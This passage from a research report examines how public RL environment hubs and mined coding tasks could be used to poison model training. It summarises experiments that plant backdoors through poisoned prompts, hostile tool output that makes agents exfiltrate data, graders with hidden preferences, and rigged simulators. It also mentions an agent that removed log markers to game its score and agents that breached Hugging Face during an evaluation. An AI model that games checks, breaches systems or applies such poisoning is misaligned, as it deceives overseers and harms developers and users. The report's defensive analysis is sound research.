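- a dataset, with a prompt in each row and whatever the scoring needs, such as a reference answer or test cases
- a rollout method, which runs the model through the task until it finishes
- a rubric, which holds one or more reward functions
- a loading function, which prepares the data and starts any resources the task needs

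A reward function can be very short. Prime Intellect's *Verifiers*, the guide to the library that environment authors use, gives an example that returns 1 if the model's last message matches the stored answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Anyone with an account can publish an environment. According to Prime Intellect's *Create & Upload Environment*, one command uploads the package under the author's name, and others can then install it unless the author marked it private. The guide lists no step where someone else reviews the package before it is published.

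Uploads go through automatic checks. An undated guide, Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub*, lists three, which cover code style, whether the environment loads, and whether a small trial evaluation runs to the end. The guide seems to be machine-generated and contradicts the official one on whether uploads start out private, so its details deserve some caution. But Prime Intellect's *Browse Environments*, a set of instructions for coding agents that search the hub, also mentions automatic checks and tells agents to keep only environments that passed the latest one. All three listed checks concern whether the package works, and none examines which behavior the reward favors.

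The same instructions prioritize environments from Prime Intellect's own account and recommend a quick trial before relying on an author's description. They also favor packages updated in roughly the last two months. This makes sense for compatibility, but people have had less time to notice problems in a recent update.

The hub has grown quickly. More than 30 researchers and companies contributed during a week of private testing in August 2025. By 27 October, it had more than 400 environments, including over 80 "reviewed implementations", according to Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025). The latest count, in Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (February 2026), was over 1,000 environments from more than 250 creators, with more than 100,000 downloads.

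At the October count, about one environment in five had been reviewed. Prime Intellect's announcement doesn't define the term, but the company's bounty program, which pays outsiders to build environments it wants, shows what a review involves. Anyone can attempt the simpler tasks, which pay $100 to $500. The larger ones pay from $1,000 to over $5,000 and go to applicants the company approves. Contributors must get a pull request merged to be paid. Prime Intellect's *prime environments PR guidelines* require that the environment run without extra configuration, follow a code style and come with sample outputs. Contributors must understand the original source in depth and be ready to explain anything in their code that "looks funny". For a larger task that ports an established benchmark, they must also reproduce the benchmark's known scores for several models.

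A reviewer who asks such questions could well notice an odd scoring rule. But the stated aim is a faithful, working implementation, and the guidelines don't mention deliberate sabotage. They also apply only to bounty work, so an author who doesn't want payment can upload an environment without this review. On the page for its command-line tool, Prime Intellect therefore overstates the checking when it describes the hub's environments as "tested and verified" by its community.

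Outsiders can also write reward code for training through bounties. The *IF-RLVR/Bench* listing on the bounty site Algora is for a training environment based on code from the research institute Ai2, and it is open to everyone. A would-be contributor described the expected work for the $200 bounty as including the reward logic. Someone had submitted a pull request by early June 2026.

### OpenEnv

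OpenEnv is both a standard for environments and a place to share them. The author puts the environment in a container that runs as a small web service. The trainer's software sends it an action and gets back a reward and an observation, which is what the agent sees next. The OpenEnv command-line tool creates a template, builds the container, checks its configuration and uploads it to Hugging Face Spaces, which hosts small applications. Anyone with a Hugging Face account can upload an environment this way. Uploads that follow the standard automatically get a web page where a person or a model can try the task and see which tools it offers.

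Users can find environments on Hugging Face, where the OpenEnv organization listed 15 Spaces in mid-2026, a few of them demonstrations or dashboards. OpenEnv's *Environments* describes its catalog as "a curated selection" and points to further community Spaces that carry a particular tag, which authors attach themselves. Somebody chose the environments in the catalog, but a trainer can't tell from that label whether the person read the scoring code. Outsiders can also offer an environment to the project's own repository by running its tests and submitting a pull request.

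A technical committee governs OpenEnv, coordinating its direction, major technical decisions, proposals and releases. By August 2026, OpenEnv listed Meta-PyTorch, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, Prime Intellect, Reflection, Unsloth, Modal, Mercor, Fleet AI and RadixArk as members. The committee's listed duties do not include approving environments that people upload to their own Spaces. The project still calls itself experimental.

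### Harbor

Harbor is an open-source package for building agent tasks and running rollouts. A Harbor task is a folder that, according to Harbor's *Registering Datasets*, contains the instructions, a settings file, a recipe for the container, a reference solution and tests. A mining pipeline assembles the same parts from GitHub, but in a Harbor task one author supplies them all.

People originally shared a collection of tasks by putting it in a public Git repository and registering it. In March 2026 Harbor (2026) replaced this with a self-service registry. Harbor's *Publishing a task* explains that authors sign in with a GitHub account and run one command, which uploads the task folder, reads its description and registers the version. No one reviews the task during this process. Tasks stay private unless the author makes them public. Authors can also publish under a new organization name,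 and the registry creates the organization immediately, so the name alone doesn't prove who published a task.

Harbor's *Create a Dataset* compares the registry to PyPI and npm, where developers publish finished Python and JavaScript packages, rather than to GitHub, where they write them. The comparison also applies to the risks, since attackers have often uploaded malicious packages to PyPI and npm.

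| | Environments Hub | OpenEnv | Harbor registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | August 2025 | October 2025 | March 2026 |
| What authors upload | Python package with data, tools and reward functions | Container that runs as a web service and returns rewards | Folder with instructions, container recipe, solution and tests |
| Who may publish | Anyone with an account | Anyone with a Hugging Face account | Anyone with a GitHub account |
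| Documented human review | Bounty work only | Pull requests to the project's repository only | None |
| What a trainer gets by default | The latest version | Whatever the server is running | The latest version |
| How to keep the task fixed | Name a version number | Run your own copy | Name a digest |

Prime Intellect's library can wrap an OpenEnv project, and Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub* links to instructions for building on Harbor tasks. Someone who publishes in one format may therefore reach trainers who use another.

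### Writing the reward directly

The pylint task could favor the name `get_annotation` only because its tests happened to import it. A contributor to the Environments Hub can directly reward any feature of a rollout that code can detect. Each reward function receives the prompt, the model's answer, the reference answer and a record of the rollout, and returns a number. The rubric multiplies each number by a weight that the contributor chose and adds up the results.

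This removes one limit on the influence of scraped tasks. Under a reward of 0 or 1, the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout passes. Suppose instead that a rubric gives 1 point for solving the task and 0.1 for a long comment above each new function, and that all 16 rollouts in a group solve the task but only 4 contain the comments.

- Mean reward: 1 + (4 × 0.1) ÷ 16 = 1.025
- Rollout with the comments: 1.1 − 1.025 = +0.075
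- Rollout without them: 1 − 1.025 = −0.025

INTELLECT-3's training used these differences as the advantage, so the push toward comments would be small. Standard GRPO also divides them by the standard deviation, which is only 0.043 here, giving advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as in the earlier example where two of eight rollouts fixed the bug. Because GRPO measures rewards relative to the group, a minor bonus can affect training as much as the task itself once every attempt succeeds. Some trainers filter out tasks that the model always solves, as Senghaas and colleagues did, which might remove such groups, depending on how the filter defines a solved task.

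Using this power makes the contributor's tampering easier to detect. Anybody who opened the source file could see a bonus for comments, whereas an odd requirement in one test among thousands of mined tasks looks like ordinary sloppiness. Some rewards are harder to inspect, however. Rubrics can call a judge model, whose preferences can't be read from the code, and packages can depend on other people's code, which a careful reviewer would also have to read.

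Hub code also runs in more sensitive places than a scraped test usually does. To train on an environment from Prime Intellect's hub, a developer installs the package and the training software imports it. Importing a Python package runs its author's code, and Prime Intellect suggests importing the package just to confirm the installation. Senghaas and colleagues describe running the model's code in sandboxes, with a separate software layer between it and the host machine. They describe no such layer for the environment package, whose reward functions run in processes that the training software manages. Kolavi and colleagues warned about this kind of arrangement. A harmful package could attack the machine or quietly return a skewed score.

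OpenEnv runs the environment in a container, which can keep its scoring code away from the trainer's files. But trainers who follow its quick-start guide also install a small client package from the environment author's Space, and that package runs on the trainer's side.

### Pinned, latest and hosted versions

Reading an environment's code protects a trainer only while the code stays the same. According to Prime Intellect's *Install & Use Environment*, the install command fetches the latest version unless the user pins a version by adding its number. Old versions stay available after an update. Prime Intellect's *env push* lists an error message for authors who try to upload under an existing version number, so a pinned version should keep its contents. A trainer who reviews version 0.1.3 and later installs without a number may get code they haven't reviewed. The new code could come from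 the author or from someone who has taken over the author's account.

A pinned package can still change through its dependencies. Prime Intellect's upload guide shows how an environment can depend on code in a separate Git repository, but the sample entry doesn't specify a commit. Unless an author or trainer adds one, each new installation may fetch different code even if the environment's version number stays the same.

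Harbor's scheme is stricter. It gives each published task a digest, which is computed from the task's files and changes if any file changes. Harbor's *Publishing a dataset* explains that a dataset is a list of tasks with their digests. When a dataset's owner adds someone else's task, Harbor records the digest of the latest version, and the task stays fixed until the owner asks for an upgrade. A trainer who runs a task directly by name doesn't get this protection automatically, because the default "latest" label moves to each new version. A loader that Meridian Labs documents for the evaluation framework Inspect AI also defaults to "latest". A digest shows only that the files haven't changed since it was recorded, so a task that rewarded the wrong behavior then still does.

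A trainer who uses a hosted environment may have no files to pin. OpenEnv's quick-start example connects to a running Space over the internet and reads the reward from its reply. The trainer's software receives the observations and the reward but not the code that produced them, and the Space's owner can replace that code during a training run. The trainer also relies on the security of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents breached during an evaluation in July 2026. OpenEnv's tool can copy a Space to the trainer's own account or run the environment on a local machine, so that later changes by the original author would not reach the trainer.

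### What INTELLECT-3 trained on

INTELLECT-3 is the best-documented case of a released model trained with a public environment hub. Before training it, Prime Intellect said that crowdsourced environments would feed into the model, and in October 2025 it said it was already training and evaluating INTELLECT-3 on environments from the community. The technical report allows a closer look. It names these environments for the reinforcement learning stage and the work around it:

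| Subject | Tasks | Where the tasks came from | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21,200 | Four published collections, including Skywork-OR1 | Matching the known answer, with a judge model rechecking rejected answers |
| Programming | 8,600 | Largely Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 | Passing up to 15 test cases |
| Science | 29,300 | MegaScience | Matching the known answer, with a judge model as well |
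| Logic | 11,600 | SynLogic | Checks adapted from SynLogic |
| Web research | 2,200 | Z.ai's DeepDive | A correct final answer |
| Software engineering (two environments) | Not stated | GitHub projects, in formats such as R2E-Gym and SWE-smith | Making the right tests go from failing to passing |

Prime Intellect published all of these environments under its own account on the hub. Outside contributors may have written some of the code, since an account name identifies only the publisher. But the evidence doesn't show that Prime Intellect ran reinforcement learning on reward code that a stranger had uploaded.

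Outsiders supplied most of the raw material. Prime Intellect's team took problems from public collections, and in the logic environment it also adapted the checking code. The software engineering environments use the kind of repository tasks that mining pipelines produce. An outsider who had influenced one of those sources could have affected INTELLECT-3's training without uploading anything to the hub, and the company's control over its own account would not have prevented this.

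Other people's environments were probably used earlier in training, when the model learned by imitation. Senghaas and colleagues report using a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, to generate examples in "other environments on the Environments Hub". These 38,400 examples contained 1.9 billion tokens, a little under 1% of the roughly 220 billion tokens in the datasets listed for imitation learning. Only the second of the two imitation stages used them, and their share of that stage may have been higher because it was smaller overall.

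The report doesn't name these other environments or explain how the team picked them. For the second stage's data as a whole, it mentions only consistent formatting of tool calls, a filter for English and compatibility with the training software. It also doesn't say whether the team kept only high-scoring attempts. If the team did, an environment's reward code would have determined which examples INTELLECT-3 imitated. If the team kept everything, the environment author's prompts and tools could still have shaped the examples, but the scoring code would have had no effect.

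INTELLECT-3 used "only a small slice" of the more than 500 environments then available, and Senghaas and colleagues call reinforcement learning on a much broader set of high-quality community environments a major next step. Prime Intellect's customers can already do this through its hosted training service, which opened to the public in February 2026 after more than 3,000 trial runs. Users name a hub environment in the service's configuration, and the sample configuration gives the name without a version number.

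## Experiments that train models on poisoned tasks

An outsider can get code into mined tasks and can publish reward code on a hub. Several research groups have tested whether training on material like this gives a model the behavior the outsider wants. The attackers in these experiments have different kinds of access. Some can only write prompts, some control part of what an agent sees while it works, and one writes the reward.

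### Poisoned prompts and an honest verifier

Guo and colleagues ran the experiment closest to reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Their attacker can add items to a training set but cannot change the model, the training code or the verifier. They used GRPO to train five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming problems. The programming problems came from competitions and coding websites, and a program checked each answer. They added 200 poisoned items, or about 2%, to each collection.

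Each poisoned item joins an ordinary problem to a harmful request, so that the model can reach the problem's answer only by complying. A refusal contains no answer, so the verifier returns 0, while a response that complies and solves the problem gets 1. The verifier works correctly, since it checks only the answer, but GRPO credits the whole response, including the harmful text. In the pylint example, long comments happened to appear in successful attempts, whereas every rewarded attempt at a poisoned item contains the harmful behavior.

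For the programming tasks, the table shows the attack success rate when the trigger was present.

| Model | Before training | Clean tasks only | Poisoned items only | Clean tasks and poisoned items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.0% | 72.8% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.2% | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 10.8% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.8% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
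| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 11.4% | 76.9% | 76.3% |

Clean training barely changed the rate, so the poisoned items caused the rise. Mixing them with 10,000 clean tasks raised the rate about as much as training on the poisoned items alone.

A developer would not have noticed the poisoning from ordinary test scores. On standard programming benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.9% before training, 41.3% after clean training and 40.9% after poisoned training. Without the trigger, the safety scores of clean and poisoned models differed by at most 0.6 points on the programming tasks. Llama3-8B's safety score fell by more than 4 points after poisoned training, but it fell just as far after clean training.

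Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers to each harmful request and counted the attack as successful if any of the eight was harmful. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate of 64.3% could therefore mean that only 8% of its answers were harmful, or as many as 64%. Its average harmfulness score, measured separately, rose from 0.05 to 0.35, which suggests that the attack had a large effect but didn't change most answers.

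The trigger also had some effect without any poisoning. On JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 prohibited requests, the original Qwen2.5-7B complied with 2% of plain requests and 18% of requests that included the trigger. A version poisoned through the mathematics tasks complied with 59%. But the original model complied with 76% under an existing method that tries to persuade it, so someone who only wanted harmful text from a model of this size would gain little from the backdoor. The result matters more as evidence that reinforcement learning with a correct verifier can instill a behavior that the developer never chose to reward.

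### How many poisoned items, and which ones

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, attack success depended on the number of poisoned items rather than their share. The attack worked about as well when they varied the amount of clean data and kept the number of poisoned items fixed. This matters for large collections such as SWE-Universe, where 200 tasks would be only 0.025% of the total. However, the largest clean collection they describe had 13,000 examples, far fewer than SWE-Universe.

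Guo and colleagues chose the 200 items by testing a larger pool of candidates on several Llama 3 models and favoring those with the most varied results. This suits GRPO, which learns only from groups with mixed results. On StrongReject, another collection of prohibited requests, the poisoned Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate was 72.0% with the full selection procedure and 25.8% without the check that a candidate worked at all. An outsider who publishes a task without testing it on similar models would probably get a rate closer to the lower figure. The Llama models were stand-ins for an unknown target, and the attack still transferred to Qwen and Mistral models.

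Guo and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses. Supervised fine-tuning needed fewer examples, as 50 poisoned ones gave Qwen2.5-3B an attack success rate of 67.4%, about as high as the 68.9% from reinforcement learning on 200 items. But the behavior spread further after reinforcement learning. On requests for harmful agent actions and malicious code, which differed from the training requests, the attack success rate was 21.7% for the original model, 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning on 200 items, and 81.9% after reinforcement learning on the same items. Guo and colleagues think supervised fine-tuning teaches particular pairs of request and response, while reinforcement learning strengthens many harmful answers the model could already give.

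Guo and colleagues tried four defenses on the finished model. Two add protective text to the prompt. CROW retrains the model on 100 clean examples to make its internal processing more consistent. CleanGen compares the model's output with that of a second model and replaces suspicious words. The defenses left the attack success rate at 56.5% to 61.5%. CROW and CleanGen worked much better against a backdoor planted by imitation, cutting its success rate from 78.8% to 23.5% and 28.5%, respectively. None of the four involves checking the training data, where the poison might have been easier to find. They acknowledge that their trigger, a long set of instructions, is easier to find with a targeted search than the short triggers common in imitation attacks.

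Longer reasoning did not protect models from the attack. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, went from 22.5% to 79.6% after poisoned training on the programming tasks. In the mathematics version, the attack succeeded slightly more often when the model wrote more than 1,500 tokens of reasoning than when it wrote fewer than 500.

An attacker who also controls the reward can use a short phrase as a trigger instead of a long set of instructions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) rewarded a model for not refusing, but only when a fixed opening phrase came before the request. The model learned to treat this arbitrary phrase as the cue for harmful answers. The author of an environment on a hub could write such a reward, but someone who only contributes pull requests could not.

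Guo and colleagues' attack would be hard to move into a mined repository task because it is in the prompt, and each prompt contains an openly harmful request. A project's maintainers would have to accept an issue containing such a request, and pipelines such as Scale-SWE would then have a model rewrite the text. The programming problems also each asked for a single written answer. The models didn't read a code base, run commands or edit files, so the experiment does not show what happens when GRPO spreads one reward over dozens of steps.

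### Contaminated workspaces and copied demonstrations

Groups that train on mined tasks by imitation, as Zhao and colleagues did, teach a smaller model, the student, to copy the attempts of a stronger model, the teacher. The teacher works inside material that other people wrote. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested what the student learns when part of that material is hostile. They call this environment poisoning.

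The attacker has no access to the training data and controls only something that the teacher will encounter, such as a web page or a tool's output. The attacker plants an instruction there to send private information to an outside server. When the teacher follows the instruction, its actions enter the training data as a demonstration, and the student learns to follow such instructions too.

Boisvert and colleagues tested this in two settings. In τ-Bench, an agent uses tools to help customers of an online shop, and the attacker controls one of the tools. In WebArena, an agent completes tasks on websites, and the attacker controls text on some of the pages.

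| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Training examples | 4,000 | 54,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Student sends data out, before training | 17% | 41% |
| Student sends data out, after training | 100% | 91.7% |
| Student completes the task, before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Student completes the task, after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

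Hostile instructions in a web page or tool output can mislead an agent without any training, an attack known as prompt injection. The rates before training measure how often this happens. Boisvert and colleagues showed the student models the same planted text before and after training, and found that training made them much more likely to obey it. Some of the increase might come from learning to use tools at all. A student trained on clean demonstrations would have separated the effect of poisoning from that of tool training, though it seems unlikely that ordinary tool training would raise the rate from 17% to 100%.

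The attack has two limits. The tests used the same trigger text that the teacher had seen, so an attacker would also have to get the finished agent to read that text. The demonstrations also contain the planted instruction and the data transfer, and someone reading them could notice both.

In the WebArena setting, poisoned examples passed the quality checks. One model wrote a goal for each recorded attempt, and another judged whether the attempt made sense for that goal. The pipeline kept only attempts with high scores, including the 1,242 poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues and the Qwen team also use judges that check mainly for coherence, but their judges examine mined tasks rather than attempts at them.

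Boisvert and colleagues then ran four safety models, built to spot harmful content, over the poisoned data. AprielGuard found 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena examples without flagging any clean ones, but only 9.7% of those from τ-Bench. GPT-OSS-Safeguard found the most on τ-Bench, 20.8%, but also flagged half of the clean examples. The other two found none. Boisvert and colleagues argue that enough poisoned examples would remain after filtering for the attack to work, but they infer this from the doses that worked in a separate experiment, not from training on the filtered data.

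In that experiment, they added poisoned demonstrations directly to the training data, which let them control the number. In τ-Bench, 40 poisoned demonstrations had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. In WebArena, the smallest number with any effect was 225, and 454 gave 99.1%. An audit that removes half of the poisoned demonstrations could therefore eliminate the behavior or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how many remain.

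The results also depended on the planted behavior. An agent can send data out and still complete its task. Boisvert and colleagues instead taught the agent to leave for a website chosen by the attacker, which usually ends the task. That attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A planted behavior that interferes with the work is easier to notice, and in reinforcement learning it would also earn less reward.

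Later reinforcement learning on clean tasks did not remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned τ-Bench model with GRPO on 200 clean tasks, rewarding only task completion. After three passes through the tasks, its completion rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate had moved from 99.7% to 99.6%. The GRPO arithmetic would suggest this result, because the trigger never appeared in the clean tasks and the rollouts would almost never contain the planted behavior for GRPO to penalize. Hu and colleagues had a similar result with a backdoor planted during pretraining.

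These results provide little evidence about what happens when the reinforcement learning itself uses poisoned environments. Boisvert and colleagues planted every backdoor through imitation learning and list this as a key limitation. They suspect that rewarding only outcomes might even reinforce a backdoor, since a poisoned attempt can still complete its task.

### A grader with a hidden preference

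In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues gave their attacker control over the reward. The attacker is an insider at an AI company, either an employee who can edit the training data and reward instructions or an untrustworthy model that the company uses as a grader. The work comes from LASR Labs, a London research program, and had not been peer reviewed.

The declared aim of the training was to make Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, answer more briefly. The hidden aim was to make it favor the United Kingdom or, in other runs, turkeys (the birds). Three scores made up the reward:

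- one based on the length of the answer
- one for coherence
- one from a grader that gave +1 for praising the target, −1 for criticizing it and 0 for not mentioning it

Draganov and colleagues also replaced some of the 500 training prompts with ones that invited the model to mention turkeys, because a model that never mentions them gets no training signal about them. They used GRPO, as Guo and colleagues did.

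With 25% of the prompts poisoned, the trained models chose the target over an alternative in more than 40% of comparisons, up from about 20%. The turkey model also answered "turkey" more often when asked to name a favorite animal in one word. The UK model didn't show the same change when asked for a favorite country. The attack planted a general preference with no trigger, rather than a backdoor.

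In another version, Draganov and colleagues selected ordinary prompts that already encouraged discussion of the UK and used them as the poisoned prompts. These came from Alpaca, the public collection that also supplied the clean prompts. With half of the 500 prompts chosen this way, the attack worked about as well as it did with 25% custom prompts. Someone reading these prompts one at a time would find nothing wrong with them. The evidence was in the grader's instructions and the unusual number of questions on one subject.

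The attack was not very stealthy by Draganov and colleagues' own standard, which required the model to keep its general abilities. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Training the model to give short answers could explain some of the drop, but a developer would probably investigate a loss of that size.

Draganov and colleagues tested three filters on the prompts before training, with random removal of 10% of the data as a baseline. A filter based on meaning found 68% of the turkey prompts while removing only 1% of the clean ones. It found 6% of the custom UK prompts, about as many as random removal did. The preference for the target fell in nearly every filtered run, but it fell about as much after random removal. Random removal should not weaken the attack, because it leaves the share of poisoned prompts roughly unchanged,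 so they could not rule out chance variation between training runs.

The filters also performed poorly on legitimate data of an unfamiliar kind. A filter based on word frequency, set to flag 10% of unpoisoned prompts, flagged 77.6% of an unpoisoned collection of harmful requests that developers use to train models to refuse. A mixture of environments from many authors would probably be similarly varied.

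An author on Prime Intellect's hub has control similar to the insider's, but only over one environment. The insider shaped a quarter or more of a small run and applied the grader to all of it, whereas one uploaded environment would usually be a small part of a large training mix. Draganov and colleagues didn't test how weak the attack becomes at 1% or 2% of training.

### Opponents and simulators that never touch the reward

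Game and robot agents provide a different kind of evidence, because they are small neural networks that learn from millions of moves, often using software published by strangers. Two experiments tested whether the publisher of that software could plant a backdoor without changing the code that calculates the victim's reward.

In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) had the attacker supply an opponent for two-player games. The opponent normally plays to win, but occasionally it makes a fixed sequence of moves, the trigger. If the victim responds with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The victim then earns real points, and its own reward function credits the moves that came before them. Liu and colleagues call this a supply-chain backdoor attack, or SCAB.

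According to their summary, the method "can successfully activate over 90% of triggered actions" with a 3% chance of starting a trigger sequence. Only one of the 12 combinations they list for Atari's Pong, Boxing and Surround exceeded 90%, reaching 91.3% in Boxing. The other 11 ranged from 31.4% to 86.5%, and the average across all 12 was 57%. The abstract of the version of *Fox in the Henhouse* at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, more accurately calls the figure a peak.

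Networks with a built-in memory were more vulnerable than networks without one in every pairing, probably because the payoff comes some time after the planted moves. The attack succeeded more often in Boxing and Surround, where players have to respond to each other, than in Pong. Raising the poisoning dose made the attack more successful but less stealthy. In one Pong setup, increasing the dose from 1% to 5% raised the success rate from 33.4% to 55.4%, while the victim's score in normal play fell from 18.8 to 12.2.

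In Boxing, where the attack worked well, the victim averaged 82.6 points against an opponent that never used the trigger and 13.1 against one that spent 30% of the game using it. In a Surround setup, a further 128,000 steps of training against normal opponents reduced the trigger's success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

Liu and colleagues note a practical obstacle. The opponent needs ordinary program code around its neural network to track its own score and switch between styles of play, and a careful user might find that code.

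Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, considered an attacker who publishes a simulator, the software that computes what happens after each action. Many robotics simulators return only the new state, and the developer's separate code calculates the reward, so the attacker can neither see nor change it. Earlier backdoor attacks on agents trained with rewards required the attacker to do at least one of the two.

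In their attack, Daze, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns at a small share of steps. If the agent then takes the attacker's chosen action, the simulator carries on as though the agent had acted normally. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for a while and carries out random actions instead. These usually lead to poor performance, so the developer's unaltered reward code gives the agent a low score. Over many attempts, the agent learns to take the chosen action whenever it sees the trigger.

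Suppose normal play from some point onward earns 10 points on average, and a period of random actions lowers this to 7. Taking the chosen action is then worth 3 points more than any alternative, even though the simulator never altered a score. During training, the chosen action doesn't lower the agent's score because the simulator substitutes a normal move. After training, the simulator no longer substitutes a move, so the agent takes the chosen action. Rathbun and colleagues demonstrated this on a wheeled robot that normally stopped for other traffic at an intersection. When the trigger appeared, the robot accelerated and crashed.

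### What the formal results assume

Rathbun and colleagues also prove that, under several conditions, a strategy can be optimal in the altered simulator only if it takes the attacker's action when the trigger is present and performs normally when the trigger is absent.

- Choosing actions at random is never part of an optimal strategy in the original task. If random behavior were sometimes good enough, the punishment would not work.
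- States with the trigger never occur in normal operation, and neither do the states that mark a spell of random actions. Otherwise the agent could not tell the situations apart.
- When the agent takes the chosen action, the simulator can carry out what the agent would normally have done. A real simulator can't ask the agent this, so the practical version of Daze needs a substitute.
- The guarantee concerns optimal strategies. It doesn't say that a training run of limited length will find one.

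The condition about random actions is easy to accept for coding, because random commands almost never fix a bug. A planted cue could be rare enough to satisfy the condition about separate states. The last condition is a more serious problem, because a coding agent trained on a few rollouts per task is far from optimal and may never try the planted behavior.

Theory also supports some optimism. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who alter rewards with a limited budget. It covers linear Markov decision processes, a simplified class of problems in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an attacker to be able to teach a chosen strategy within the budget. Some of these problems are naturally robust, so an attack would need a very large budget even if the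 developer used a standard algorithm with no defenses.

These findings are consistent with the proof for Daze, because that attacker changes what actions do in the few states where the trigger appears and has no limit on the size of the punishment. An attacker whose changes to the reward are limited may be unable to induce some behaviors. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied their test to deep reinforcement learning environments, by approximating them as linear problems, and report that it separated vulnerable cases from robust ones. Neither paper covers language models, and it's unclear whether a linear approximation could usefully describe a coding agent's work.

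### Has anyone poisoned a repository-level agent this way?

No published experiment appears to have trained a repository-level coding agent on poisoned tasks scraped from public code. Studies of agents that rewrite their own instructions after a poisoned benchmark don't test this, because the model's parameters stay the same.

None of the closest experiments uses poisoned reinforcement learning to train multi-step coding agents while limiting the attacker to part of the training process. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a verifier that had not been tampered with, but on problems that a model answers in one response. Boisvert and colleagues used agents that take many steps in a contaminated environment, but they planted the behavior through imitation learning and on tasks outside software engineering. *It's Just a Small Weapon* includes reinforcement learning on SWE-smith's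 repository tasks, but only as an unpoisoned comparison of 50 steps. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) backdoored multi-step coding agents with success rates of up to 96.2%, but their attacker controls all of the training data and the training method, then publishes the finished model.

The language models were also small by current standards. The largest, in Boisvert and colleagues' direct poisoning experiment, had 32 billion parameters, whereas INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion. The effect of size isn't consistent, so a developer has no grounds to assume that a larger model would resist poisoning. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters had an attack success rate of 47%, and three models with 7 to 32 billion all reached about 99.7%. Guo and colleagues' rates on programming tasks fell slightly as the Qwen models grew, while Hu and colleagues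 found that poison in pretraining worked better in larger models.

Most of the poison was visible to anyone who read the data. Guo and colleagues' items contain harmful requests, and Boisvert and colleagues' examples show private data being sent to an unknown server. An odd but harmless-looking test in a pull request would be harder to spot but might also have less effect. Guo and colleagues' items tied the behavior tightly to the reward, in a form they had tested beforehand. A contributor to a repository would have to create the same link through tests. A pipeline would then choose the task, perhaps rewrite its description, and mix it with thousands of others.

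The experiments also differ in how much of the attacker's access an outsider would have. In most of them, the attacker's access is closer to that of someone who publishes an environment on a hub than to that of someone who contributes to a repository.

| Experiment | What the attacker controlled | What a repository contributor would lack | What a hub author would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 200 finished prompts in a training set | Control of the final prompt, which pipelines may rewrite, and a plausible reason for a harmful request | Only a trainer who uses the environment without reading its prompts |
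| Boisvert and colleagues | A tool's output or text on web pages that a teacher model saw | Evidence that the method works in code, and enough tasks to supply 2% to 5% of the examples | Enough use of the environment to supply 2% to 5% of the examples |
| Draganov and colleagues | The grader for the whole run and at least 25% of the prompts | Any control of the grader, since tests only pass or fail | Influence over the rest of the run, outside the author's own environment |
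| Liu and colleagues | A game opponent that could lose on purpose | An equivalent, because mined bug fixes have no opponent | Evidence that the method works on language models |
| Rathbun and colleagues | How a simulator carried out the agent's actions | Control of the harness, which carries out the agent's commands | Evidence that the method works on language models |

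## Experiments in which agents rewrite their own instructions after a poisoned benchmark

Some coding agents change their behavior without any model training by editing their own harness, including their tools and standing instructions, after attempting a benchmark. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether someone who controls only the benchmark could make three such agents write insecure code. The attack depends on coding tasks whose tests require the attacker's chosen behavior, which makes it relevant to mined tasks.

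The title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described how to alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software, so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program and copies its own alterations into any new version of itself that it compiles. Even someone who recompiled the compiler from clean source code would get a compromised one. Self-modifying agents raise a similar worry because each version writes the next.

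### Selection by score

The three systems repeat the same cycle:

1. The current version of the agent attempts the benchmark tasks, and tests score its solutions.
2. A model reads the records of those attempts and proposes a change to the agent.
3. The system makes the change, which produces a new version.
4. The new version attempts the benchmark, and its score affects whether later versions build on it.

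These systems have the model write a lesson in words or code, whereas GRPO adjusts the model's parameters. They keep or discard the lesson based partly on the benchmark score. The model can therefore learn more from failed attempts than it does under GRPO. Even if every attempt fails, it can read the error messages and write a rule for avoiding those errors.

Selecting agents by score can also go wrong without an attacker. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an agent that was supposed to stop inventing tool use. One version removed the log markers used to detect the invented tool use, so it scored well without solving the problem.

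### The certificate benchmark

When a program fetches a page over HTTPS, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and the program normally refuses to connect if it can't verify the certificate. A program that skips this check still works, but someone who intercepts the connection can impersonate the server. Skipping the check is sometimes reasonable, for example when connecting to an internal test server that issued its own certificate.

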